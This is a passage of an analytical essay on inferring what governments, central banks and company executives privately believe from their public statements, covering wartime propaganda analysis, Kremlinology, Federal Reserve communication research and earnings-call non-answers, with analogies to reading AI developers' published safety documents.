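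British propaganda analysts disagreed, and the CIA reviewer singled out their reasoning as brilliant. They assumed that German propaganda would not deliberately mislead the German people on an issue like this, so Germany must really have some kind of new weapon. They reasoned that Goebbels wanted to raise morale, but that the public would lose patience and stop believing him if he promised retaliation too early. They therefore assumed he would make the promise at most three months before he expected to keep it. When his promises became firm towards the end of 1943, the analysts could work out roughly when German leaders expected to attack.

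German records allow a partial check of this inference about an expectation. In *Nazi Domestic Propaganda and Popular Response, 1943-45*, Kirwin (1979) used orders to the press, reports on public morale and other German documents to trace how the propagandists handled the theme. By the early summer of 1943, the promise had become the most important support for German morale. Many Germans reasoned much as the British analysts did: their leaders repeated the promise so often that they could not risk its being false. Most of the public apparently expected the attack by the beginning of autumn.

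The propagandists then learned that retaliation could not begin for a considerable time, and became more careful. On 6 July they forbade the press to discuss it except when reporting ministers' speeches. In September the Nazi Party reminded its representatives that it was wrong to name a date. This is good evidence for the premise about Goebbels's caution, because the people around him restrained their promises when they knew they could not keep them soon.

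Hitler's radio address in early September prompted Goebbels to return to the subject. By the end of October Goebbels was saying that the day of retribution was "drawing slowly but surely nearer". On 5 December the journalist Hans Schwarz van Berk wrote that the date now depended only on choosing the right psychological moment, not on finishing the weapon. Newspapers became even bolder before Christmas. Kirwin concludes that the propagandists themselves seem to have believed the attack was close.

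The British analysts were wrong about when the attack would come. The first flying bomb landed in Britain on 13 June 1944, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. Goebbels (1944), in *The Question of Revenge*, dated the first attack to the night of 16 June. The dates differ because the launch crews managed to launch only a handful of missiles on 13 June, and the sustained bombardment began on the night of 15–16 June. By either date, the attack came more than six months after Schwarz van Berk's article, more than twice the longest interval the analysts had allowed. Production problems and Allied bombing of the launch sites had delayed it.

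The British analysts seem to have read the German leaders' expectation correctly, but anyone who used it to predict the date of the attack would have been off by months. Studying the broadcasts more closely wouldn't have corrected the error, because the people writing them had made the same mistake.

Kirwin offers the confident tone of the December article as perhaps the best evidence of what the propagandists believed then. But the British analysts had also relied on tone, so it can't confirm their reading independently. The propagandists also had other reasons to sound confident, since heavy raids on Berlin had begun in late November and the public badly needed something to hope for. Goebbels's later behaviour does support the British view of him. In a diary entry for 18 June 1944, quoted by the German Propaganda Archive, he worried that people were already betting on the war ending within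 days, and recorded that he had told the press and radio to reduce the revenge propaganda.

The American analysts did less well on the V-weapons than the British. Two differences may help explain this, though neither is a documented cause. First, the British government had other evidence. Its reconnaissance aircraft began deliberately photographing the test site at Peenemünde in April 1943, and GHDI, a collection of documents on German history, reproduces a June 1943 Air Scientific Intelligence report on German rockets. Second, the Americans had less detailed records of the broadcasts that mattered. According to Mercado, their weekly report on Nazi propaganda drew on transcripts of German broadcasts to foreign countries, but only on weekly summaries of programmes for Germans at home. The promises of retaliation were mainly for the home audience, and a summary can easily omit a small change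 in wording.

Analysts could interpret official statements well when they had the material. During a short lull in British bombing in June 1943, German media immediately paid less attention to Germany's own small raids on Britain. American analysts inferred that the earlier reports had been meant to console Germans under bombardment, and Kirwin agrees.

### Reading Moscow and Peking

Hans Speier, a refugee scholar who headed the service's German section, required his analysts to sort statements by the speaker's authority. He traced his approach to another refugee, the philosopher Leo Strauss, whose 1941 essay *Persecution and the Art of Writing* explains how to read authors who lived under repression and hid their real views between the lines to get past censors. In *The Communication of Hidden Meaning*, Speier later argued that people in power also hide meanings, through allegory, disputed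 historical symbols, messages that different audiences will understand differently, and silence.

From 1947 the American service concentrated on communist media. Myron Rush, who worked there before writing a book on Soviet politics, suggested why careful reading might work. He argued that Soviet leaders used newspapers to send officials below them "esoteric communications", his term for texts whose full meaning only part of the audience could grasp. A provincial party secretary could learn which faction was winning from an article in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, that ordinary readers thought was only about steel. Outsiders have some reason to trust the hidden message, because leaders who mislead the officials carrying out their policies will end up with the wrong policies being carried out.

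The people who read Soviet texts in this way became known as Kremlinologists. They watched the order in which newspapers listed the leaders, and who was missing. On 28 June 1953 *Pravda* reported that the Soviet leadership had attended an opera, but did not list Lavrenty Beria, the head of the security police, among them. A reader who kept such lists could tell that something had probably happened to Beria, but not what. His colleagues had arrested him two days earlier, and they announced it on 10 July. Rush noticed an even smaller sign in 1955, when *Pravda* began to capitalise Nikita Khrushchev's title of First Secretary. He took this to mean that Khrushchev was claiming supremacy over the other leaders, and in 1957 Khrushchev defeated his main rivals.

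Kremlinologists also tracked set phrases, and it helped to know how often a government had used a phrase before. In 1971, for example, the Chinese Foreign Ministry issued a "serious warning" about an American aircraft that had allegedly entered Chinese airspace. It was the 496th such warning since 1958, and China had not retaliated after any of the others. If each warning had carried even a 0.6% chance of retaliation, there would have been only about a 5% chance of seeing none after 495 warnings. An analyst could therefore treat the new one as routine unless something else had changed.

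In December 1978 the analysts checked some Chinese warnings to Vietnam against their files. The warnings contained threatening phrases that China had not used since it invaded India in 1962, and two months later Chinese troops entered Vietnam. FBIS says only that it would not have been rash to expect an attack, which is weaker evidence than a record of someone predicting one. The rule that these phrases signaled an attack also rested on one precedent, though China had apparently not used them as a bluff in the 16 years since. Their absence did not guarantee peace, because Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in 1969 without China using them.

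According to *Propanal* (Terrazas, 2021), a history of early American propaganda analysis, analysts used an unusual Chinese propaganda campaign to estimate the size of the Chinese force in Korea at the beginning of November 1950. They put it at 100,000 at the very least and possibly many times more, when other intelligence organisations were reporting 18,000 "volunteers". The analysts were much closer, as China had sent roughly 200,000 troops or more. But this was an estimate of an intervention already under way, not a forecast, because Chinese troops had begun crossing into Korea on 19 October.

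American readers of China's statements mostly misjudged whether it would intervene at all. On 30 September Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, said publicly that China would not stand by while imperialists invaded its neighbour, and a few days later he sent a more explicit warning through the Indian ambassador. American officials understood these plain warnings but thought he was bluffing. On 12 October the CIA judged that full-scale intervention was not probable that year.

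Readers could also make the opposite mistake and believe a falsehood. In September 1962 the Soviet news agency TASS said the Soviet Union had no need to place missiles in any other country, such as Cuba, while Soviet ships were carrying missiles there. Lying to foreigners did the Soviet leaders much less harm than misleading their own officials, at least until an American aircraft photographed the sites.

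Nobody seems to have scored inferences about Soviet and Chinese statements as George scored those about Germany. The remaining cases are ones people remembered because they turned out well or badly, so no one can calculate a success rate from them.

### Objections inside the CIA

CIA staff disagreed about how far to trust the method. In May 1954 the agency's Office of Current Intelligence, which produced day-to-day reporting, questioned some assumptions behind the propaganda analysts' inferences. According to Terrazas, the office wanted the analysts to report only the nature and direction of the propaganda, and called any conclusions beyond that "dangerous" and "hazardous".

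The objection makes sense because the chain of reasoning is long. Suppose an analyst has a 90% chance of getting each of three steps right: inferring the propaganda goal from the broadcast, the leaders' expectation from the goal, and their policy from the expectation. If a mistake at any step makes the final answer wrong, the analyst gets the policy right only 73% of the time. An analyst who infers only the goal is more likely to be right, but leaves out most of what a government wants to know.

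Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the CIA's most important estimates, disagreed, and in January 1954 he recommended making propaganda analysis a continuing part of the intelligence process. A RAND study also supported propaganda analysis and proposed keeping the propaganda analysts separate from the political analysts, so that their conclusions would count as independent evidence. The Office of Current Intelligence thought propaganda analysis was useful only in combination with other work.

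There are good reasons both to show propaganda analysts other intelligence and to withhold it. If an analyst has already read a secret report that China is about to attack, finding a threat in a Chinese editorial adds little evidence, because the analyst was looking for one. But analysts who see only propaganda may look in the wrong place, as the Americans did before the invasion of North Africa. One remedy is to tell analysts which questions matter without telling them what other sources suggest.

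Some of the evidence offered for the method was weak. Terrazas describes internal reviews that went back over old propaganda and concluded that analysis would have predicted Yugoslavia's break with the Soviet bloc, possibly several weeks ahead, and might have predicted the Berlin blockade. But the reviewers already knew what had happened, which made warnings much easier to find. Terrazas also suggests that the best measure of the method's effectiveness is that the CIA and the Army kept using it for decades, but they could have kept using it for reasons other than its accuracy.

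The analysts also had difficulty explaining their reasoning. FBIS admits that conclusions its staff found obvious often failed to persuade the people who read their reports, and that some recruits never learned to do the work. The memo attributes this to context, which experienced analysts absorb without noticing. That may be correct, but a sceptic at the CIA would have found it hard to tell whether an analyst understood the context or was imagining things.

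### The missing fission papers

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred from American silence that fission research had become secret because someone was trying to build a bomb. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, and the American journal *Physical Review* had printed a short report of their result. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force near Voronezh, Flerov looked through foreign journals in the university library for reactions. He found none, and he noticed that the leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

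The historian David Holloway tells the story in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), and Flerov's letter survives, so the story is more than a legend. The letter's influence is less certain, because Stalin may not have read it and Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports from London on British bomb research since the autumn of 1941. When the government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942, those reports probably mattered more than the empty journals.

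Flerov was right that the United States was working on a bomb, but the silence in American journals was weaker evidence for this than he thought. American physicists had begun voluntarily holding back papers on fission in 1940 because they were afraid of helping Germany. The United States did not commit to a serious attempt at a bomb until late 1941. If it had decided against one, the journals might have looked much the same to Flerov in Voronezh. Many nuclear physicists had also left the field to work on radar, which would have reduced the number of papers anyway.

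The missing papers showed quite clearly that American physicists considered fission a sensitive subject. Flerov needed his own knowledge of physics to draw a plausible conclusion from this about what a government was building. An outsider who notices that AI developers publish less than they used to faces a similar gap between evidence and conclusion, and commercial rivalry is one more possible explanation.

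### Conditions that made the method work

The analysts did best when a few people controlled the wording. FBIS explicitly assumed that leaders controlled the media and used them deliberately, so a departure from the usual line was significant. A new phrase could reflect a change of policy, a dispute over policy, a change in circumstances or just a change in propaganda tactics, but an analyst could at least rule out an editor's personal choice.

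Under Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of *glasnost*, or openness, Soviet newspapers started printing controversial opinions, and an unusual article was no longer a reliable signal from the leadership. FBIS proposed to work out the rules editors now used to accept or reject material. It noted that its analysts had also wondered in 1956, under Khrushchev, whether they would soon be out of work, but had found that systematic reading became more important. Still, although greater freedom to publish gives outsiders more to read, it makes each unusual statement weaker evidence of what the leaders think. A developer's system card is more like the older *Pravda* in this respect than its researchers' social media posts are.

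Analysts needed long files of past usage just as much. By 1988 some of the FBIS files covered 40 or more years of communist public statements, organised by theme and speaker, and the service had strict rules for keeping them complete. The 496th warning and the threats to Vietnam came from the same government, and both would have worried a newcomer. Analysts could tell only from the files that the warning was routine and the threats were rare. No AI developer has a comparable history. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is only three years old, and companies have repeatedly changed their thresholds and report formats in that time, so an outsider often can't tell whether a new phrase reflects a new belief or a new template.

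Analysts also needed to find out when they were wrong, preferably as quickly as the players who got feedback in Jin and colleagues' experiment. The wartime analysts got quick feedback on events such as an invasion. But evidence of what German leaders had privately believed came only after Germany's defeat, in time for George to judge the analysts' methods but too late to improve their wartime reports. Readers of Soviet statements lacked even this late evidence for most of the Cold War. They could see whom the leadership had promoted or dismissed, but the files that would have explained why stayed closed for decades.

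## What do central bank statements reveal about what the bank knows?

Unlike readers of *Pravda*, people who study the statements of the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, can later learn much about its private views. The Fed's Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), made up of governors and regional bank presidents, sets the main interest rate at eight scheduled meetings a year and publishes a short statement after each. About five years later, the Fed releases the transcript, the staff's internal forecasts and the alternative statements the staff drafted. Economists can therefore check their inferences against records of decades of meetings, whereas George could check wartime inferences only against the captured records of one defeated government.

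The statements are also easy to compare, because the committee usually edits the previous one word by word. According to *Making a Statement*, a post in the newsletter stayathomemacro, the committee has issued a statement after every policy change since 1994 and after every meeting since January 2000. Traders react within minutes, before other news arrives, so researchers can see how they interpreted a statement. The committee knows that people draw inferences from its actions. According to the minutes of its June 2003 meeting, one argument against cutting rates by half a percentage point was that people might think policymakers were more worried about the economy than they were.

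### The case that the Fed reveals what it knows

If the Fed knows more about the economy than other forecasters do, an unexpected change in interest rates should reveal some of that knowledge. Economists call this the information effect.

Romer and Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, compared the Fed's internal inflation forecasts with those of commercial forecasters. The best combination of the two gave the Fed's forecast a weight close to one and the commercial forecast a weight close to zero, so someone who had both could have ignored the commercial one. They also found that commercial forecasters changed their forecasts in response to the Fed's policy moves, as if trying to work out what the Fed knew. Romer and Romer thought the Fed's forecasts were better because it spent far more on forecasting than any commercial firm did.

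Their data ended in 1991. *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* found that between 1992 and 2001 the Fed kept its forecasting advantage only for inflation, and only over a very short horizon.

Nakamura and Steinsson (2018), in *High-Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality*, revived the idea with a different kind of evidence. They measured how far short-term interest rates moved in the 30 minutes around each scheduled Fed announcement. Rates already reflect what investors expect, so this movement measures how much the Fed surprised them. They then checked how the average forecast of economic growth in Blue Chip, a monthly survey of about 50 professional forecasters, changed over the same month.

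Nakamura and Steinsson found that when interest rates rose unexpectedly, forecasters raised their growth forecasts by about 0.92 percentage points for each percentage point of surprise. (Even the larger surprises were only about a tenth of a point.) Standard theory predicts that forecasters would expect less growth, because higher rates slow the economy. Nakamura and Steinsson suggested that forecasters took a surprise increase to mean that the Fed had seen signs of a stronger economy.

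### The same news in the same month

Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*, first reproduced the 0.92 using the same 120 announcements from 1995 to 2014, then checked which announcements influenced it most. Of the top eight, four came when the economy was clearly weakening (March 2001, September 2007, January 2008 and April 2008) and four when it was strengthening.

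September 2007 shows what may have gone wrong. Blue Chip surveys its forecasters in the first few days of each month. On 7 September, after that month's survey, the government reported that employment had fallen in August, for the first time in four years. On 18 September the Fed cut its rate by more than investors expected. By the October survey, forecasters had lowered their growth forecasts by 0.2 points. They could have been responding to the employment report, but someone who saw only the two surveys and the surprise cut might conclude that the Fed had revealed bad news.

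To test this explanation, Bauer and Swanson repeated the analysis for 1990 to 2019 and added measures of the news available before each announcement, such as employment figures, inflation data and stock prices. The table gives the change in the average forecast for each percentage point of upward surprise.

| Forecast | Ignoring the news | Allowing for the news | Standard theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
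| Economic growth | +0.33 | −0.59 | a fall |
| Unemployment | −0.39 | +0.33 | a rise |
| Inflation | +0.29 | −0.04 | a fall |

Once they allowed for the news, the growth and unemployment figures changed sign and agreed with standard theory, and the effect on inflation almost disappeared. Even without that adjustment, the growth result was weaker than in Nakamura and Steinsson's shorter period, and no longer statistically significant.

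But if the news was public, why did the Fed's response surprise investors? Bauer and Swanson's answer is that investors could see the economy but misjudged how strongly the Fed would react to it. In their model, everyone observes the state of the economy, x. The Fed sets its rate at a times x, plus a random deviation ε. Investors don't know a, and their best estimate of it is â. So

surprise = (a − â)x + ε.

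Suppose x is 2, and investors think a is 0.5 when it is really 0.7. With no random deviation, they expect a rate of 1 and get 1.4. They learn from the surprise of 0.4 that the Fed responds to a strong economy more forcefully than they had thought, but they learn nothing about the economy itself because they had already seen x.

If investors underestimate for years how strongly the Fed responds to the economy, the Fed will tend to surprise them with higher rates than they expect in good times and lower rates in bad times. Forecasters will revise their forecasts in the same directions, for their own reasons. Bauer and Swanson suggest that the Fed became more responsive over the period, which would have made the strength of its response hard to learn. The data support this account, because public news released before the announcements predicted between 12% and 20% of the variation in the surprises.

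In July 2019 they also wrote to all 52 forecasting firms in the Blue Chip panel, and 36 replied. If the interest rate were unexpectedly high, 18 said they would lower their growth forecast, 13 would leave it alone and 5 said it depended on other factors. None would routinely raise it. One of the five said they would ask themselves, "Does the Fed know something?" The Fed also publishes its policymakers' economic projections, and 24 of the 34 firms that answered a question about these said they didn't revise their forecasts in response.

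Forecasters sell their forecasts and may not want to admit learning from a competitor. Bauer and Swanson acknowledge that overconfidence could have affected the replies. But Macroeconomic Advisers, a prize-winning firm, sent its clients daily estimates of growth in the current and next quarters, and in records going back to 2002 it had never changed them because of an FOMC announcement.

The Fed may not have had much private knowledge to reveal. Between 1990 and 2013, its staff's forecasts of unemployment, growth and inflation over the current and next three quarters were about as accurate as Blue Chip's. The exception was current-quarter inflation, where the Fed's typical error was 0.89 percentage points and Blue Chip's was 1.15. So the Fed knew more than others about prices in the next few weeks, but little more about where the economy was heading.

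Bauer and Swanson don't claim that the information effect is zero, and they studied only the announcements after meetings. They cite Cieslak and Schrimpf, who found a larger role for information in the minutes and the chair's speeches.

Economists still disagree about this. Ai and Hu (2025) defend a version of the information effect in which the response to a surprise changes over time, and report that asset prices behave as their model predicts. *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (2026) suggests that broad market-based measures of surprise may mix policy changes with information or with media interpretations of a decision. In *Monetary Policy Shocks*, Fernández-Fuertes (2025) used language models to predict each Fed decision from what the Fed had published before the meeting. The remaining surprises were less noisy than market-based ones, and unexpected tightening was followed by a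 lasting fall in inflation, as standard theory predicts. We would expect this if investors had overlooked things a careful reader could have known. But a language model trained on later text may have memorized the decisions it is supposed to predict, a risk with any method of this kind.

### Mistaking shared evidence for secret knowledge

Nakamura and Steinsson's inference was reasonable, and it took careful work to show what was wrong with it. The general error is to credit a speaker with secret knowledge when the audience has seen the same evidence. This error is hard to notice because the inference often appears to succeed. An outsider who reads a gloomy statement as a sign that the Fed expects a recession may be right about both the recession and the Fed's expectation, and still have learned nothing that wasn't in the employment report.

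The remedy is to ask how probable the statement was given what everyone already knew. Suppose an AI developer publishes a wary passage about cyberattacks. In an ordinary month, it might write such a passage 60% of the time if its private tests were alarming and 15% of the time if they weren't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. If outside testers had published alarming results the week before, those rates might rise to 90% and 75%, because the developer would look careless if it didn't write one. The ratio would then be only 1.2. The outside results are a reason for concern, but the developer's wording adds almost no evidence beyond them.

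Investors learned from the Fed's surprises how strongly the Fed reacts to news. Similarly, unusually cautious wording from a developer may show that the company responds to risks earlier than outsiders had assumed, rather than that it has seen a greater risk. Outsiders can begin to distinguish these explanations if they have a record of how the company has responded to past evidence.

### What the rejected drafts add

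Before each meeting, Fed staff draft several versions of the statement. At least one is more dovish than the main draft (leaning towards lower interest rates), and at least one is more hawkish (leaning towards higher ones). *Deciphering Federal Reserve Communication via Text Analysis of Alternative FOMC Statements* (Doh, Song and Yang, 2026) used these drafts to measure the tone of the statement the committee released.

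In a June 2022 version of the paper, Doh and colleagues covered 103 statements from March 2004 to December 2016. They used a language model to score how similar any two texts are in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. If S is that score, then

tone = [S(released, hawkish) − S(released, dovish)] / [1 − S(hawkish, dovish)].

For example, if the released statement has a similarity of 0.95 to the hawkish draft and 0.91 to the dovish one, and the two drafts have a similarity of 0.90 to each other, the tone is (0.95 − 0.91)/(1 − 0.90), or 0.4, which is moderately hawkish. They multiplied the tone by the statement's novelty, which is 1 minus its similarity to the previous statement. A hawkish statement that only repeats the previous one therefore scores zero.

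To measure how much each statement surprised investors, the researchers used movements in bond prices to estimate what investors had expected. They chose the estimates to make the surprises line up with bond prices, so a link between the two is partly built in. Stock prices, which are a fairer check, fell by about 0.2% to 0.4% after a hawkish surprise of typical size (one standard deviation).

The drafts also let them estimate how stocks would have moved if the committee had used different words. In November 2010 the committee said that rates would stay low "for an extended period", while the dovish draft promised this "at least through the mid-2012". They estimate that stocks would have risen by 0.39% with the dovish wording instead of falling by 0.11%. In December 2016 the committee expected "only gradual increases" in rates. They estimate that stocks would have fallen by 1.1% instead of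 rising slightly if it had used the hawkish draft's "additional gradual increases".

The drafts help in inferring private beliefs because they show what else the committee could plausibly have published. Outsiders reading a system card usually don't know which sentences the developer considered and dropped. Even with the drafts, it is hard to tell what the committee believed. Its members may have rejected the 2012 date because they expected to raise rates sooner, or because they didn't want to be bound by any date. Nine months later they did name one, promising low rates "at least through mid-2013", and they kept rates near zero until December 2015.

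Caution is also needed because staff write the hawkish and dovish drafts to surprise investors in opposite directions, so the drafts reflect what staff think investors expect as well as what policymakers might want to say. In addition, the similarity score can't always be used to determine which draft is more dovish. In September 2014 the dovish draft tied future rates to a level of inflation, and the method couldn't account for how soon inflation would reach it, so Doh and colleagues had to set the tone for that meeting themselves.

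A single statement also has to represent the views of many people. *Bargaining over Words* (Ahn, Cook and Doh, 2025) uses transcripts and statements to study how members negotiate over the language. University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes wide and lasting disagreements behind the committee's united front. When members seem to differ in how much inflation they will tolerate, they often actually disagree about how many jobs would be lost by reducing it. *Policymakers' Uncertainty* (Cieslak, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) found that members favoured a more hawkish policy when they privately expressed more uncertainty about inflation. A hawkish statement may therefore reflect the committee's uncertainty about inflation rather than a confident expectation that it will be high.

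### Reading a chair's voice

At press conferences the chair takes questions without a script, which gives outsiders a chance to catch something that nobody vetted. Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2023), in *The Voice of Monetary Policy*, studied the chairs' tone of voice in 692 answers from 36 press conferences between April 2011 and June 2019. They trained a neural network on recordings of actors speaking set phrases in different emotions. It identified the intended emotion in 84% of the recordings they had held back for testing. They then had it label each of the chairs' answers as positive, negative or neutral, and scored each press conference as

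tone = (positive − negative) / (positive + negative).

A more positive tone of voice went with higher stock prices, even after accounting for the Fed's actions and what it said. The link was weak on the same day, but after five days stocks were about 1% higher for each one-point increase in tone, similar to their response to a typical surprise in the Fed's guidance on future rates. The confidence intervals are wide because the sample has only 68 meetings, nearly half of them without a press conference.

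It is less certain that the network measures emotion. According to the *Online Appendix for "The Voice of Monetary Policy"*, it classed none of the 243 answers Ben Bernanke gave in his 12 press conferences as chair as neutral. It labelled nearly all of his early answers as happy or pleasantly surprised, which is implausible for answers about subjects like the unemployment rate. This suggests that the network, which was trained on actors, may partly be responding to the sound of his voice. Gorodnichenko and colleagues compared some scores with press coverage, but this is weak support. In the accepted manuscript, two of the three reports they quote about Janet Yellen's September 2015 press conference date from June 2014.

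Changes within one speaker's scores are more believable. Bernanke's score fell to −0.89 in September 2013, with 1 positive answer and 17 negative ones. Reporters had repeatedly asked him about an alleged mistake at his June press conference and about his own future. He may well have sounded unhappy, but those questions would explain that at least as well as a gloomy private forecast.

The study shows that investors may respond to a chair's voice, but it doesn't show that the voice reveals what the chair believes. Gorodnichenko and colleagues say they don't know whether any given change in tone was deliberate. To test whether tone reveals belief, a researcher would need to compare the chair's tone with the transcripts and staff forecasts from the same meetings.

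The chair's remarks at press conferences seem to be informative about policy. Byun, Fees and colleagues (2026), in *The Fed's Fine Tune*, used language models to score the Fed's communications and found that press conferences correlate with future policy more closely than statements do. The models scored over three-quarters of statements as entirely hawkish, entirely dovish or entirely neutral, compared with about a quarter of press conferences. A chair who talks for an hour can give both sides of an argument, which is often impossible in a few paragraphs that a committee has to agree on. But this is evidence about the Fed's intentions, which chairs want people to understand, and some of the correlation may exist because the chair's remarks and later policy both reflect the same public data.

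### When committee members learned that the record would be public

Transcripts are good evidence of private belief only if people spoke freely. The Fed had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and members thought that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, Fed chair Alan Greenspan discovered and revealed that staff had typed up the recordings before erasing them and had kept the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish all future ones after a five-year delay. Members had therefore spoken for years before they knew to expect publication.

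Greenspan had warned Congress that if members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) had to worry about half-formed ideas becoming public, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) tested this by using software to sort what each member said into topics. After members learned that transcripts would be published, meetings became less interactive and more scripted, and members cited more numbers.

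The economy also changed after 1993, which could have altered the discussion by itself. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Newer members have less of a reputation, so publication should matter more to them. In the first part of the meeting, where members present prepared views on the economy, the newer ones used more numbers and covered more topics than before, relative to their colleagues. In the less scripted policy discussion that follows, they interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

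So publication seems to have made newer members both better prepared and more conformist. Hansen and colleagues also found that newer members afterwards had more influence on the topics that others, especially Greenspan, raised, and they conclude that the better preparation mattered at least as much as the conformity. That is good for the committee's work, but the conformity is a serious problem for anyone using the transcripts to find out what members privately thought, because newer members may have kept their doubts to themselves. The comparison also can't detect changes that affected new and experienced members equally, so it may understate how guarded the meetings became.

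Figures in Calomiris (2020) imply that dissents by the Fed's governors also fell, from 204 between 1957 and 1993 to only 4 in the next 20 years. Calomiris argues that members settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. Publication can't be the whole explanation, because the regional bank presidents also knew their words would be public and still dissented 72 times in those 20 years. But anyone who judged the governors' beliefs by their votes would have wrongly concluded that they had stopped disagreeing.

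The transcripts from before 1993 are therefore better evidence of private belief than later ones. Internal records at AI developers could change in the same way, because staff may write fewer candid messages if they expect a court or regulator to read them.

### How an AI developer differs

The Fed has to issue a statement after each scheduled meeting, so readers learn nothing from the timing of those statements. An unscheduled announcement is informative in itself, because the committee has typically made one when it wanted to cut rates quickly in a weakening economy. AI developers mostly choose when to publish. OpenAI's August post about Astra didn't follow a regular meeting, and readers had no previous version to compare it with line by line.

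The Fed also has a publicly known objective, set by Congress, of stable prices and maximum employment. Even so, professional investors with money at stake misjudged for years how strongly it would respond to economic news. Outsiders know much less about how a developer weighs safety against revenue and competition. Their estimate of the parameter *a* in Bauer and Swanson's model could therefore be far off, so a surprising statement from a developer is more likely to reflect priorities they had misjudged.

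Even the Fed can change the format of its statements. ABN AMRO's *FOMC Watch* reported that the committee removed more than half of the statement's content in June 2026, under its new chair, Kevin Warsh. Warsh also gave no guidance on future rates. The committee presumably cut most of the missing phrases because Warsh prefers shorter statements, not because it had changed its mind about the economy.

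The Fed needs the public to understand its statements. Bernanke has described monetary policy as "98% talk and 2% action", because what households and investors expect the Fed to do affects the economy before it acts. If the public misreads a statement, policy works less well, so the Fed has a reason to correct the mistake. A developer's safeguards work equally well whether or not anyone understands the system card, so an ambiguous sentence can stay in the card even if nobody at the company intended the ambiguity.

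## What do company executives' non-answers predict?

Every quarter, executives of large listed companies discuss their results and take questions from stock analysts on an earnings call. These companies resemble AI developers more closely than the Federal Reserve does, because they have competitors and trade secrets. Their next results come three months later, so researchers can compare millions of answers with what happened next, but researchers rarely learn what the executives believed at the time.

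### Finding the non-answers

*Non-answers during conference calls* (Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2019), an early version of a 2021 article, describes a program that searches transcripts for explicit refusals ("we do not disclose those numbers"), claims of inability ("I don't know") and postponements ("let's discuss it after the call"). Two online workers read each of 1,796 randomly chosen responses and marked any non-answers, and research assistants settled disagreements. Gow and colleagues used 1,296 of the responses to develop the search patterns and the other 500 to test them.

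In the test, the program classified 89% of the 500 responses correctly. It found 79% of the non-answers, and 59% of the responses it flagged were non-answers. These published rates imply that 71 of the responses were non-answers, and that the program found 56 of them and wrongly flagged 39 other responses. A program that never flagged anything would therefore have been right 86% of the time, only slightly less often than this one. A flag is still useful evidence, because the program was about 8.7 times as likely to flag a non-answer as any other response.

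The program missed the non-answer "We are not at liberty to share that right now" because it didn't recognise "share" as a verb of disclosure. It also can't tell when an executive changes the subject. When someone asked Adobe's chief executive why the company's software cost more in Australia, he kept talking about the importance of another Adobe product. He didn't answer the question, but his reply contained no phrase that the program could have caught.

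Gow and colleagues then ran the program on about two million answers from 2002 to 2015, and it flagged about 11% of them. Refusals were the most common, at 8.2% of answers, followed by claims of inability at 3.6%. Postponements were only 0.2%, probably because American rules forbid companies to give favoured analysts information in private. The overall rate was stable over time and differed little between industries. But the program had flagged 19% of the test responses, so those may not have been typical, and its error rates could differ in the full sample.

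### One behaviour with two causes

In the abstract of the final version, Gow and colleagues report that executives tend to give non-answers to questions about performance, though less so when the news is good, and to questions about proprietary information, especially when competition is intense. So an analyst can't tell from a refusal alone whether the executive is hiding weak results or protecting a plan from rivals.

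Overfelt (2021), in *What Executives Are Really Saying When They Dodge Questions*, describes how Rodney Sacks, the chief executive of Monster Beverage, was asked in May 2020 about a new competitor in energy drinks. He replied that it would be inappropriate to disclose the company's plans, "but rest assured, we do have plans". Sacks could sensibly have given this answer whether the plans were excellent or desperate.

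In the 2019 draft, executives were 6.5 percentage points more likely to give a non-answer to a question about products than to other questions in the same call. This is a good comparison because the company, its finances and its habits are the same for every question in a call. The gap was only 0.2 to 0.5 points wider when competition was higher by a typical amount (one standard deviation). Gow and colleagues also found that non-answers became more common in industries where imports from China had grown faster, which supports the view that competition causes some of them.

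The link with a company's later performance was much weaker. After allowing for recent results, companies whose future profitability was one standard deviation higher had non-answer rates only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points lower. Using the larger figure and an average rate of 11%, a company heading for profits one standard deviation below average would give non-answers to about 11.4% of questions, compared with 10.6% for a company heading for profits one standard deviation above average. A non-answer is only about 1.07 times as likely from the first company as from the second, so an outsider who hears one and knows nothing about the question should barely change their estimate of the company's prospects. These figures average over all kinds of questions, and a refusal to discuss next quarter's sales may well be more informative than a refusal to discuss a product launch.

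Executives were also more likely to give non-answers when analysts' questions were negative, complicated or very detailed. Analysts presumably ask more negative questions when they already know something has gone wrong. If so, part of the link between non-answers and poor performance comes from public information, as with the Fed's surprises.

Companies can also become more open overall while becoming more guarded on some topics. Those about to sell shares or bonds gave fewer non-answers overall, as we would expect when they need investors' trust. But they gave more non-answers to questions about future performance, probably because their legal liability for such statements is higher before a sale. An analyst could therefore mistake legal caution for a sign of bad prospects.

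Companies in serious trouble sometimes have the strongest reason to talk. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, companies close to failure reduced their non-answers more than healthier ones did. (This result was no longer statistically significant when Gow and colleagues counted only refusals.)

### Does a falling share price prove investors right?

Hollander, Pronk and Roelofsen (2010), in *Does Silence Speak?*, hand-coded the non-answers in calls that 681 companies held in 2004. They found strong evidence that investors interpret silence as bad news. The best predictors of a non-answer included the company's size, its performance, its risk of lawsuits and how much of the chief executive's pay depended on the share price. Hollander and colleagues found that executives with more share-based pay were less likely to leave questions unanswered, but Gow and colleagues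 found no such link for non-answers in general and found that these executives were more likely to refuse to answer.

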